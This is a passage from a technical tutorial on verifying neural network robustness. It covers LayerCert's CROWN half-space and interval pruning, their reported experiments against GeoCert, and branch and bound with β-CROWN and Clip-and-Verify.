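where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm from CROWN's last step. CROWN's lower bound on the margin over the ball is $g(x_0)-U\|A\|_q$, which is positive exactly when $d_0$ exceeds $U$. The half-space then misses the ball, and the proof is complete without a search. If CROWN's proof fails, the half-space reaches into the ball, but it still shows which part of the ball can contain a decision boundary.

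LayerCert projects the input onto the half-space $M$ and starts from the first-layer region that contains the projected point, at distance $d_0$ instead of 0. It then drops every face that does not meet $M$ and measures the distances to the other faces only within $M$, which adds one inequality to each convex program. Any verifier that gives a linear lower bound on the margin can supply the half-space, and Lim and colleagues mention Fast-Lin as an alternative.

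In the example, CROWN's bound at radius $r$ is $2-2r-x_1$. At radius 0.8 this is $0.4-x_1$, so any decision boundary lies in the half-space $x_1\ge 0.4$. The search starts at $(0.4,\,0)$, where both neurons are on. The region with both neurons off lies entirely to the left of the half-space, so LayerCert never enters it. The other three regions overlap the half-space.

From the starting point, the search finds the two regions with one neuron on, both at distance 0.4. The interval test discards them. In the region with both neurons on, the decision boundary is at $x_1=1$, outside the ball, so the search ends and proves robustness at 0.8.

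In this example, the interval test removes three regions and the half-space removes only one. But the half-space keeps the search from ever reaching some regions, so LayerCert also avoids computing distances to their faces. LayerCert can apply the interval test to a region only after the search has reached it.

LayerCert starts at distance 0.4, even though CROWN can certify the example at radii below 2/3, because CROWN's lines are looser on the ball of radius 0.8 than on a smaller one. A second CROWN run could prove that no boundary lies within, say, 0.66 of the input, but this would leave a shell between distances 0.66 and 0.8 to search. The shell surrounds the input and is not convex, so LayerCert could not start from a single nearest point and work outward. Using the half-space means starting closer to the input, but the set left to search is convex.

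Lim and colleagues describe these techniques for a single rival class. With several rivals, each has its own half-space, and the union of these half-spaces is usually not convex. One could search for each rival separately, but this repeats part of the search. One could also enclose the parts of the ball that lie in any of the half-spaces in a single convex set, though this may lose much of the benefit of starting from a half-space.

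### Why LayerCert still finds the nearest boundary

Suppose the nearest decision-boundary point $v^*$, where the margin is zero, lies within the ball. The search still finds it, for three reasons.

- The interval bound for any region that contains $v^*$ is at most zero, because the bound can't exceed the margin at a point in the region. LayerCert discards only regions with a positive bound, so it keeps all the regions that contain $v^*$.
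- CROWN's function satisfies $g(v^*)\le 0$, so $v^*$ lies in $M$.
- Let $v_0$ be the nearest point of $M$ to the input. The straight line from $v_0$ to $v^*$ stays in $M$, because $M$ is convex. The distance from the input never falls along this line, since it is a convex function and has its minimum over $M$ at $v_0$. The line crosses first-layer regions through faces that meet $M$ and are no farther away than $v^*$. The search therefore reaches the first-layer region that contains $v^*$ before it passes that distance.

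The same argument applies inside that region. The region's intersection with $M$ is also convex, so a straight line from the intersection's nearest point leads to the child that contains $v^*$, and so on down to the last layer. If the line passes through a point where several faces meet, the search can cross them one after another at the same distance.

The interval bound must be strictly positive, because a decision boundary can touch the region when the bound is zero. This happens in the example at radius 1. With one neuron on, the interval bound is $2-2=0$, and the margin is zero at the corner $(1,1)$.

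### How the radius affects the two techniques

Both techniques work better on small balls. In the example they give the following results:

| $U$ | Half-space | Search starts at | Regions discarded by the interval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $x_1\ge 0.6$ | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.8 | $x_1\ge 0.4$ | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | $x_1\ge 0.2$ | 0.2 | 3 |
| 1.0 | $x_1\ge 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | $x_1\ge -0.4$ | 0 | 1 |

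At radius 1, the boundary of the half-space passes through the input, so there is no head start. The half-space still rules out the left half of the ball, including all of the region where both neurons are off except its corner at the origin. At radius 1.2, the input and part of every region lie inside the half-space.

LayerCert therefore benefits from having a close upper bound $U$ on the radius before the search begins. If an attack returns a point much farther away than the nearest adversarial example, CROWN has to cover a larger ball than necessary. LayerCert computes the half-space only once, so the half-space does not tighten when $U$ falls later. It remains valid on the smaller ball, but a new one would usually be tighter.

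GeoCert's Lipschitz variant, by contrast, starts its search at 2/3 for every radius in the table, because the Fast-Lip constant for this network is 3 and the margin at the origin is 2. But the Lipschitz term only changes the order in which GeoCert explores regions and does not exclude any part of the ball in advance.

### Using a smaller convex set

$M$ can be any convex set that contains all the decision boundaries in the ball, and a half-space is the simplest choice. A smaller set meets fewer regions, and its nearest point may be farther from the input. However, computing the distance to each face or decision boundary requires solving a convex program that includes the constraints defining $M$, so a complicated set makes each program slower to solve.

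Lim and colleagues suggest the linear program over the ReLU triangles as a tighter alternative. It describes $M$ with extra variables for the neurons' outputs and several inequalities for each unstable neuron. For the 60-neuron network, it could add dozens of variables to each program, while the half-space adds one inequality. It would also reduce the hierarchy's advantage, since the programs at the first layer would no longer be small.

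In the two-input example, the triangles would not help, because they give the same half-space as CROWN. The inequality that couples the two neurons, $h_1+h_2\le x_1+r$, would require $x_1\ge 1.2$ for a boundary at radius 0.8, which would complete the proof immediately.

An intermediate option is to use several half-spaces. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, enclose all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For any direction $c$, they compute a lower bound on $c\cdot x$ over those inputs, which gives one half-space. The intersection of half-spaces for many directions approaches the smallest convex set that contains the inputs. In LayerCert, the outputs would be those with a zero or negative margin, and $k$ half-spaces would add only $k$ inequalities to each program.

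Good half-spaces are hard to compute quickly. A linear program could find each one, but it would need tight limits on the hidden neurons, and computing those with more linear programs is slow. Kotha and colleagues instead improve the bounds by gradient ascent, much as α-CROWN does. Their algorithm, INVPROP, also uses the condition on the output to tighten the limits on neurons in earlier layers. These limits then only have to hold for inputs that meet the condition, so they can be much narrower than usual.

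This makes the layers depend on one another in both directions, so one sweep through the network is not enough. On a benchmark in which a network controls a moving object, repeated sweeps narrowed the neurons' limits by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the enclosing set by about four orders of magnitude. Once the limits are tight, the algorithm can reuse them for every new direction. That benchmark has only two inputs, though, and for an image with hundreds of pixels, a manageable number of half-spaces may leave much more room around the decision boundaries.

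### Recomputing the set during the search

LayerCert can also compute a new half-space for each region it takes from the queue. Lim and colleagues describe this recursive version but leave testing it to future work. The recursive version passes the region's fixed neuron states to the relaxation, which can then treat those neurons as exactly linear or zero. The new set $M'$ is valid only inside that region, so the region's children use $M'$ while its siblings keep the older $M$.

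In the example at radius 0.8, the interval test had to keep the region with both neurons on. With both states fixed, CROWN no longer uses a sloping upper line and gets the exact margin, $2-2x_1$. A decision boundary would require $x_1\ge1$, which is outside the ball, so LayerCert could discard the region before creating any children.

Choosing where to do this extra computation involves a trade-off. Discarding a region near the first layer removes many descendants, but most neurons are still open there and CROWN's bound is loose. The bound is tight near the last layer, where few descendants are left to remove. A CROWN run also takes far more computation than an interval pass. Lim and colleagues expect the best combination of relaxation and frequency to depend heavily on the network's width and depth.

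Even without fixing any neurons, a second CROWN run can help. At radius 0.8, the first half-space confines any decision boundary to the part of the ball where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. On this smaller box, both neurons' inputs range from −0.4 to 1.6 instead of from −1.6 to 1.6. The upper line for each neuron becomes $0.8z+0.32$, and the new bound is

$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ 2-0.8(z_1+z_2)-0.64\ =\ 1.36-1.6x_1.$$

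Any decision boundary would now have to lie at $x_1\ge0.85$, which is outside the ball, so two CROWN runs are enough to prove robustness, although one was not. At radius 1, the first half-space gives no head start, but later runs increase the head start to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each of these runs halves the remaining distance to the true boundary.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, tested repeated restriction in branch and bound. Their simpler version, relaxed clipping, uses the half-space to shrink the box of possible inputs. For a constraint $a\cdot x+c\le0$ and an input with $a_i>0$, the new upper limit is

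$$x_i\ \le\ \frac{-c-\sum_{j\ne i}\min(a_jx_j)}{a_i},$$

where each minimum is over the current range of $x_j$. Inputs with a negative coefficient get a new lower limit in the same way. Updating all the limits takes time proportional to the number of inputs and gives the smallest box that contains the remaining set.

They then evaluate the neurons' stored linear formulas over the smaller box instead of running the full bound computation again. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds. The same shortcut could make recursive restriction in LayerCert much faster, although the stored formulas would not reflect all the newly fixed neurons.

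The tighter version, complete clipping, also optimises individual neurons' limits over the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, the dual problem has a single variable, and sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients solves it exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one dual variable at a time. For this task, a general linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds per round, while the specialised method took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card.

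Zhou and colleagues compared the two versions on three competition benchmarks. The networks control physical systems with a stability guarantee (lsnc), help aircraft avoid collisions (acasxu) or replace parts of computer systems (nn4sys). The table lists subproblem counts in millions and total times in seconds. The relaxed version in this table clips each box after splitting it.

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, relaxed | Subproblems, complete | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
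|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 | 66.4 | 5.3 | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| acasxu | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but it is the fastest version only on lsnc. There it leaves a twelfth as many subproblems as relaxed clipping but takes only 14% less time. On nn4sys it removes another 7% of the subproblems but takes more than twice as long. The times without clipping appear to come from a competition report, so the comparison between the two clipping versions is more reliable.

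Complete clipping, the tighter version, can help far more on harder problems. To prove a drone controller stable, the verifier took 209,504 seconds with relaxed clipping and 78,818 seconds with complete clipping. Without clipping, it did not finish within three days. With a larger set of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 104,614 seconds.

These results don't transfer directly to LayerCert, because a branch-and-bound verifier can process many subproblems together on a graphics card, while LayerCert solves a separate convex program for each face. A restriction that takes a few milliseconds to compute is more likely to save time overall when each subproblem it removes would have required a call to a convex solver.

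## What the LayerCert experiments show about each relaxation

Lim and colleagues timed four versions of LayerCert: with no relaxation, with interval pruning, with the CROWN start, and with both. They also ran GeoCert with and without its Lipschitz term.

The twelve test networks separate handwritten 1s from 7s. They are fully connected, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and were trained with the same settings as GeoCert's test networks. Eleven have hidden layers of equal size, so "2 × 50" below means two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The twelfth has hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons.

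Each method ran on 100 images per network, using one CPU core and no graphics card, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The search began with $U=0.3$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or $U=3.0$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, and ended when it found the exact radius or proved that the radius was at least $U$.

### Results in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Each cell gives the average number of linear programs per image, then the average time in seconds.

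| Network | GeoCert, Lipschitz | Plain LayerCert | Interval pruning | CROWN start | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 183.4 / 11.11 | 227.7 / 8.60 | 208.1 / 7.72 | 116.7 / 5.80 | 116.7 / 5.82 |
| 4 × 20 | 154.7 / 18.36 | 111.8 / 5.62 | 90.7 / 3.52 | 73.7 / 3.43 | 67.2 / 2.83 |
| 4 × 30 | 16.4 / 1.61 | 12.1 / 0.68 | 10.7 / 0.56 | 11.5 / 0.63 | 10.5 / 0.56 |
| 2 × 50 | 506.9 / 117.66 | 1,620.0 / 111.61 | 1,778.5 / 111.63 | 378.4 / 24.49 | 378.3 / 24.21 |
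| 3 × 50 | 923.8 / 316.74 | 3,131.7 / 239.81 | 3,400.4 / 216.51 | 1,959.2 / 158.46 | 1,843.9 / 127.97 |
| 4 × 50 | 510.0 / 269.39 | 826.3 / 99.61 | 771.9 / 83.38 | 438.6 / 57.67 | 422.2 / 53.81 |

Plain LayerCert was faster than both versions of GeoCert on all twelve networks, so part of the speedup came without relaxations. On the 4 × 20 network, searching layer by layer cut the time from 18.36 to 5.62 seconds, and adding both relaxations cut it to 2.83. On 2 × 50, plain LayerCert was only 5% faster than GeoCert with the Lipschitz term, and nearly all the remaining improvement came from CROWN.

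CROWN had its largest effect on that network, where it cut the number of linear programs by 77% and the running time by 78%. Interval pruning left the time unchanged. CROWN runs only once per image, so it adds little to the running time when the search would otherwise solve over a thousand programs.

On the 4 × 20 network, the two relaxations saved almost the same amount of time, although CROWN removed 38 programs per image and interval pruning only 21. Interval pruning saved about 0.10 seconds per program removed, and CROWN about 0.06. Interval pruning also saved more time per program removed on nearly all the networks where both reduced the number of programs, probably because it removes programs only at later layers, where they have more constraints and take longer to solve.

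Interval pruning removed more programs than CROWN did on only two networks, 4 × 30 and the one with layers of 10, 50 and 10. Both were already easy to verify, and interval pruning saved between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds per image.

### How timeouts distort the averages

Lim and colleagues recorded each timeout as 1,800 seconds, which adds 18 seconds to an average over 100 images, so an average below 18 seconds means that no image timed out. All four versions of LayerCert averaged less than 18 seconds on six of the twelve networks, including 2 × 20, 4 × 20 and 4 × 30, and these six give the clearest comparison. On them, interval pruning removed between 1 and 19% of the programs, and CROWN removed between 5 and 49%.

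The results on the larger networks are harder to interpret. With interval pruning, the recorded number of programs rose by 10% on 2 × 50 and by 9% on 3 × 50, almost certainly because the counts for unfinished searches include only the programs solved before the time limit. Pruning can't add programs to a search that finishes, since it only discards regions that contain no decision boundary within $U$. If it removes mostly the slower programs, more of the faster ones fit into the half hour, so a higher count can mean that the search got further. On 3 × 50, where every method timed out on at least one image, the average time fell by 10% even as the count rose.

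Unfinished searches also make GeoCert look better than it is. On the 3 × 50 network, GeoCert without the Lipschitz term solved an average of 1,567.1 programs, half as many as plain LayerCert, but only because it got through fewer before time ran out. By LayerCert's theorem, GeoCert can't solve fewer programs than LayerCert when both searches finish and process regions in the same order.

Timeouts distort the running times differently, because a search that would have taken five hours counts as half an hour. The averages therefore tend to understate the saving when the slower method times out more often. The averages also don't show how many images benefited. On 2 × 50, the CROWN start saved 8,712 seconds over the 100 images. Each image can account for at most 1,800 of these seconds, so at least five images became faster, but the average would be the same if the other 95 had not changed.

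Dolan and Moré warn in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that a few hard problems can dominate an average and that any penalty for a failed run is subjective. They recommend plotting the whole distribution instead. Lim and colleagues plotted how many images each method finishes within a given time, and LayerCert with both relaxations consistently finished more than GeoCert with the Lipschitz term. However, those plots leave out the versions with a single relaxation, so only the averages show what each relaxation contributes.

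### Results in the $\ell_2$ norm

The programs are now quadratic, and the table again gives their average number and the average time in seconds.

| Network | Plain LayerCert | Interval pruning | CROWN start | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 36.4 / 1.34 | 36.4 / 1.38 | 28.9 / 1.20 | 28.9 / 1.24 |
| 4 × 20 | 27.9 / 1.43 | 24.0 / 1.12 | 25.4 / 1.95 | 22.7 / 1.74 |
| 5 × 20 | 29.0 / 49.45 | 29.0 / 49.35 | 27.8 / 52.12 | 27.8 / 51.87 |
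| 4 × 30 | 7.5 / 0.50 | 6.3 / 0.43 | 7.5 / 0.54 | 6.3 / 0.44 |
| 2 × 50 | 48.7 / 3.81 | 48.7 / 3.85 | 32.4 / 2.87 | 32.4 / 2.90 |
| 3 × 50 | 112.1 / 10.19 | 110.6 / 9.93 | 88.0 / 7.48 | 86.5 / 7.26 |

There are fewer programs to remove in this norm. Plain LayerCert solved 48.7 programs per image on the 2 × 50 network, compared with 1,620.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. CROWN also removed a smaller share of the programs than in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on all twelve networks.

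Interval pruning removed no programs on seven networks, including all three with two hidden layers. On six of them it added 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per image. On the seventh, 5 × 20, the time fell by 0.10 seconds, which must be noise. A program typically takes around 0.05 seconds, so interval pruning saves time overall if it removes about one program per image, as it did on 4 × 20 and 4 × 30.

The shape of the ball probably explains why interval pruning does so little. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is already a box, so interval arithmetic loses nothing at the input. As published, the test first replaces an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 3.0 with a box in which every pixel can change by 3.0 at once, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the corners of this box are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. CROWN's last step avoids this loss. Lim and colleagues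 did not measure how tight the bounds were, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### Solver failures

Some of the $\ell_2$ times depend more on the solvers than on the relaxations. LayerCert and GeoCert tried to solve each program with ECOS first, then with OSQP if ECOS failed, and with the much slower SCS if both failed. Lim and colleagues report that ECOS and OSQP failed often in the $\ell_2$ norm, whatever settings they tried, but rarely in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

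On the 5 × 20 network, dividing plain LayerCert's average time by its average number of programs gives 0.08 seconds per program in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 1.7 seconds in the $\ell_2$ norm. The small differences between the four versions on this network therefore mean little.

Solver failures may also explain why CROWN slowed LayerCert on 4 × 20, where it removed 2.5 programs per image but raised the time from 1.43 to 1.95 seconds. The CROWN computation itself is very unlikely to take half a second, since CROWN added only 0.03 and 0.04 seconds on the two networks where it removed no programs. But the half-space adds an inequality to every program, which may have made ECOS and OSQP fail more often. A few long SCS runs would be enough to cause the slowdown, which totals 52 seconds over 100 images. Lim and colleagues do not break the failures down by method, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

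ECOS is known to have difficulty solving quadratic programs accurately. *Clarabel* (2024), which introduces a newer solver of that name, reports that ECOS failed to reach full accuracy on 48.2% of one standard set of quadratic programs but on only 6.5% of a set of feasible linear programs. The paper attributes part of this to badly conditioned objectives. That can't be the cause in LayerCert, where the objective is a distance that weights all pixels equally, so the constraints are a more likely cause. The Clarabel solver failed on 8.8% of the same quadratic programs. It is now the default for linear and second-order cone programs in CVXPY, the modelling package that Lim and colleagues used, so repeating the $\ell_2$ experiment with it would be a fairly simple way to separate the two effects.

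### Depth and width

For networks with 20 neurons per layer, interval pruning removed 9, 22, 19 and 12% of the linear programs in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with two, three, four and five hidden layers, respectively. CROWN removed 49, 60, 34 and 29%. Both percentages rose from two to three hidden layers, then fell as more layers were added.

Two opposing effects could produce this pattern for interval pruning. In a network with two hidden layers, LayerCert can apply the interval test only to first-layer regions. With more layers, it has more chances to discard a region, and each discarded region has more descendants. But interval bounds also get looser with depth, and *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this loss of precision can grow exponentially.

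Interval bounds also get looser as layers get wider. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a network with random weights, one hidden layer of $d$ neurons and no ReLUs. The expected width of the network's true output range is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$ times the expected width that interval arithmetic gives, which is a factor of 0.28 for 20 neurons and 0.18 for 50. This agrees with the results for the two-layer networks, where interval pruning removed 9% of the programs when each layer had 20 neurons but under 1% when each had 30.

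The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because Lim and colleagues tested only one network of each shape. GeoCert without the Lipschitz term needed 3,297.7 linear programs per image on the 3 × 20 network, 82.0 on the 5 × 20 and 18.0 on the 4 × 30. What a network learns evidently matters at least as much as its size. Isolating the effect of depth or width would require several networks of each shape, trained from different random starting weights.

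Training could matter even more for interval pruning. On one CIFAR-10 network, Mao and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after training on interval bounds. LayerCert's interval test might discard far more regions in a network trained on interval bounds, but the experiments did not include one.

### Whether to use both relaxations

Lim and colleagues recommend using both relaxations in general, because one sometimes helps much more than the other and combining them adds little overhead. Their results in the $\ell_\infty$ norm support this. LayerCert with both relaxations was the fastest method, or tied for fastest, on ten of the twelve networks, and was at most 0.04 seconds slower than the fastest version on the other two.

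Using both relaxations together saves less than the sum of their separate savings. On 4 × 20, interval pruning removed 21.1 programs and CROWN removed 38.1, but together they removed 44.6 rather than 59.2. On 3 × 30, interval pruning alone removed 31.9 programs per image, but it removed none once CROWN had restricted the search. Apparently CROWN's half-space had already excluded everything that the interval test would have discarded.

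The advice is weaker in the $\ell_2$ norm. The combination still needed the fewest programs, or tied for the fewest, on every network. But it was fastest or tied for fastest on only four of the twelve, and on three it was slower than plain LayerCert. When it wasn't fastest, the difference was usually tiny, but on 4 × 20 and 5 × 20 it took 0.62 and 2.52 seconds longer than interval pruning alone, probably because of the solvers.

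Interval pruning is the safer of the two additions. Across all 24 combinations of network and norm, adding it to the CROWN version never increased the time per image by more than 0.04 seconds, and it saved 30 seconds on the 3 × 50 network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. CROWN can save much more, but it changes every convex program in the search, so it is worth checking that the solver still works well with the extra constraint.

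The experiments may also understate what CROWN can do, because LayerCert computed its half-space for balls of radius 0.3 and 3.0. These are about 1.6 and 1.9 times the average exact radii that Jordan and colleagues found on two networks of the same shapes, so a quick attack beforehand would often have given a smaller $U$.

### What the experiments leave open

With two classes, a single half-space is enough. Ten classes would need nine searches or a larger convex set, so CROWN's benefit could shrink considerably. The networks are also very small, with at most 200 hidden neurons in the main experiments. Lim and colleagues also tested four larger networks, up to five layers of 60 neurons, on ten images for which no method could finish. That test compared only two methods, GeoCert with the Lipschitz term and LayerCert with both relaxations, so it did not measure the effect of either relaxation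 on its own.

Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work, but LayerCert can be roughly compared with a MILP because both have been tested against GeoCert. In Jordan and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ tests, the MILP was 5.9 times as fast as GeoCert on the 2 × 20 network and 1.4 times as fast on the one with layers of 10, 50 and 10. LayerCert with both relaxations was 1.9 to 3.9 times as fast as the two versions of GeoCert on the first network and 2.7 to 3.0 times as fast on the second. These figures suggest that the MILP would be faster than LayerCert on the first network and slower on the second, but the two sets of experiments used different computers and solvers.

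Current MILP-based verifiers would be harder for LayerCert to beat. Ladner and colleagues note that, for small networks, α,β-CROWN can also solve a mixed-integer program whose neuron bounds come from α-CROWN, a tighter version of the relaxation LayerCert uses.

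## Branch and bound with CROWN at every node

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program at every node of the search tree, but the leading ones now run CROWN instead. CROWN's backward substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics card can bound many subproblems at once, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way.

### One split, step by step

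Consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, where

$$z_1=x_1+x_2+1,\qquad z_2=2x_1+x_2+2,\qquad \text{margin}=1.5+2h_1-h_2.$$

The smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust on this square. Interval arithmetic bounds $z_1$ between −1 and 3 and $z_2$ between −1 and 5, so both neurons are unstable. Because CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.17 even with the best slopes, the verifier has to split on one of the unstable neurons. In the child where that neuron is on, $h=z$ replaces the enclosing lines, and in the child where it is off, $h=0$ replaces them. The verifier then bounds the margin again in both children, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest further.

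Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1, then neuron 2. The table gives the bounds from CROWN and from β-CROWN, a version that also uses the split constraints.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | CROWN | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| not fixed | not fixed | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| on | not fixed | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| off | not fixed | −3.5 | −0.17 |
| on | on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | off | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| off | on | −3.5 | 0.5 |
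| off | off | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With plain CROWN, the lower bounds for two of the four final cases stay negative even though no neurons are left to split. CROWN replaces the fixed neurons with their exact formulas but still minimises over the whole square, including inputs that do not belong to the case. For example, with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, the margin is $1.5-z_2$. Its minimum over the square is −3.5, at the corner $(1,1)$, but $z_1=3$ there, so neuron 1 is on.

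### Multipliers for the split constraints

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the missing constraints back with Lagrange multipliers. In the same case, every relevant input satisfies $z_1\le 0$, so adding $2z_1$ to the margin can only lower it. The sum is

$$1.5-z_2+2z_1=1.5+x_2,$$

which is at least 0.5 on the whole square. The added term penalises the corner $(1,1)$ heavily in the right direction: it raises the formula there by 6, so an input outside the case no longer determines the minimum.

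In general, each fixed neuron gets a multiplier $\beta_i\ge 0$. If $g(x)$ is CROWN's formula for a network with one hidden layer, the new bound is

$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \min_{x\in\text{ball}}\Big(g(x)+\sum_{i\ \text{off}}\beta_i z_i-\sum_{i\ \text{on}}\beta_i z_i\Big).$$

In deeper networks, β-CROWN adds each neuron's term when the backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer, then carries it back to the input with the other terms. The inner minimum still has the closed form from CROWN's last step. All added terms are zero or negative within the subproblem, so any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. The verifier can improve the multipliers and slopes together with a few steps of gradient ascent, and can stop at any point.

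With the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, provided both use the same limits on the hidden neurons. Wang and colleagues compared several verifiers on 100 tasks for a CIFAR-10 network, allowing up to one hour per task. Two of the rows below use different rules, BaBSR and FSB, for choosing which neuron to split.

| Verifier | Bound at each node | Average time (s) | Average branches | Timeouts |
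|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear program | 2,367.78 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | CROWN | 695.01 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule | β-CROWN | 226.06 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with FSB's rule | β-CROWN | 118.23 | 208,018 | 3% |

Dividing time by branches gives about 2.3 seconds per branch with linear programs and 0.6 milliseconds with β-CROWN and FSB, a ratio of about 4,000. The times for the first two verifiers come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware account for part of the gap. Fast-and-Complete, the 2021 verifier that introduced α-CROWN, already used a graphics card but ignored the split constraints. It needed a linear-programming solver to settle cases that CROWN couldn't.

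### Why the search remains exact

A positive bound proves that a subproblem contains no misclassified point, so pruning never discards one. The search has finitely many cases because it has finitely many neurons to fix. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons, the network is linear there and the best multipliers give the exact minimum margin. If that minimum is negative, the point that attains it is a real adversarial example.

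Some combinations of on and off states contain no inputs at all. Plain CROWN may keep returning a negative bound for such a case, but β-CROWN can detect it because the bound then has no upper limit. In the example, replace the constant 2 in $z_2$ by 2.1. No input in the square now has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Giving both neurons the multiplier $t$ adds

$$t(z_2-z_1)=t(x_1+1.1)\ \ge\ 0.1t,$$

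which grows without limit as $t$ increases.

This argument assumes exact arithmetic and multipliers that reach their best values. Rounding can affect the result for inputs very close to a decision boundary, so the 2026 competition tightened its checks. Ladner and colleagues report that an adversarial example must now satisfy the original constraints without any tolerance to count as evidence against another tool's proof.

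### Choosing the neuron to split

Neuron 1 was a poor choice for the first split in the example. Both children had the same β-CROWN bound as the root, and the proof took seven bounds. Splitting neuron 2 first gives the children bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, which settles both without further splits, so the proof takes three bounds.

BaBSR's rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. FSB, short for filtered smart branching, takes the few splits with the highest estimates, runs bound propagation on their children, and chooses the split with the largest improvement. In Wang and colleagues' test, FSB cut the number of branches by 59% and the time by 48%, even with the extra bound propagation.

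Both rules score a split mainly by its effect on the bound. MN-BaB, a verifier by Ferrari and others, divides a split's estimated improvement by the estimated time needed to process its children. A split with an estimated improvement of 0.3 and a time of three units then ranks below one with an improvement of 0.2 and a time of one unit. Accounting for time matters most when the verifier recomputes limits on hidden neurons after a split, because fixing a neuron near the input can change the limits in many later layers, while fixing one near the output leaves little to recompute.

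### What a child inherits

A child contains only inputs that its parent also contains, so everything proved about the parent still holds. The child can therefore reuse:

- the limits on all hidden neurons,
- the slopes of the lower lines,
- the multipliers for neurons fixed earlier,
- the parent's lower bound on the margin, as a floor under its own.

The child's gradient ascent starts from the parent's slopes and multipliers. In the example, the best multiplier with neuron 1 off is 5/3. If the verifier then fixes neuron 2 as on and keeps this multiplier, the bound is 0.17, so the case needs no optimisation. With a multiplier of zero, the starting bound would be −3.5.

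The newly fixed neuron also needs a multiplier, and its starting value can be computed from the parent's slope. Suppose the neuron had weight $w>0$ in the margin and lower slope $a$, so that it contributed $waz$ to the parent's formula. Fixing it as on changes this term to $wz$, and a multiplier of $w(1-a)$ changes it back. Fixing it as off removes the term, and a multiplier of $wa$ restores it. Starting the multiplier at zero can make the first bound worse than the parent's, as it did in two rows of the table. In the example, $w=2$ and the best root slope is 5/6, so the multipliers start at 1/3 for the on-child and 5/3 for the off-child, which happen to be the best values for these children.

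Upper bounds can also be warm-started. E-Globe searches for adversarial examples at the nodes by solving a nonlinear program that keeps the ReLUs exact. A child's program differs only slightly from its parent's, so the solver can start from the parent's solution.

### Computing the limits once

The inherited limits stay valid, but they become looser than necessary as the search goes deeper. In the example, neuron 2 keeps its limits of −1 and 5 after neuron 1 is fixed. But neuron 2's true upper limit is 1 when neuron 1 is off, and its true lower limit is 0 when neuron 1 is on. Updating these limits would settle both children without another split.

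β-CROWN can do this by treating each hidden neuron as an output and optimising separate slopes and multipliers for it. But there may be thousands of hidden neurons and only a few margins. Zhou and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that most implementations therefore compute the limits once at the root, usually with α-CROWN, and optimise only the final bound at later nodes.

In the example, updating the limits reduces the number of bounds on the margin from seven to three, but the verifier also has to compute four new limits, two for each child, so the total is still seven. If updating makes each node take 100 times as long to process, it has to shrink the tree more than a hundredfold to save time. The verifier computes the root limits only once, and every node in the tree benefits if they are tighter, so it can be worth spending more time on them. For some small MNIST networks, Wang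 and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing limits with a MILP solver before the search began, and found that this helped.

### Refreshing the limits with Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify updates the limits without another backward substitution. The root computation has already enclosed each unstable neuron between two linear formulas in the network's input:

$$\underline a\cdot x+\underline c\ \le\ z\ \le\ \overline a\cdot x+\overline c.$$

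If a split requires $z\ge0$, the upper formula must also be at least zero. If it requires $z\le0$, the lower formula must be at most zero. Either way, the split becomes a linear constraint on the input. At each node, Clip-and-Verify then does the following:

1. Look up the stored constraints for all neurons fixed so far.
2. Use relaxed clipping, the method from the LayerCert section, to shrink the box of possible inputs. If the box becomes empty, discard the node.
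3. Evaluate the hidden neurons' stored formulas over the smaller box to get new limits.
4. Select the neurons whose loose limits seem to weaken the margin bound most, and tighten their limits further with complete clipping.
5. Run β-CROWN on the margin with the new limits.

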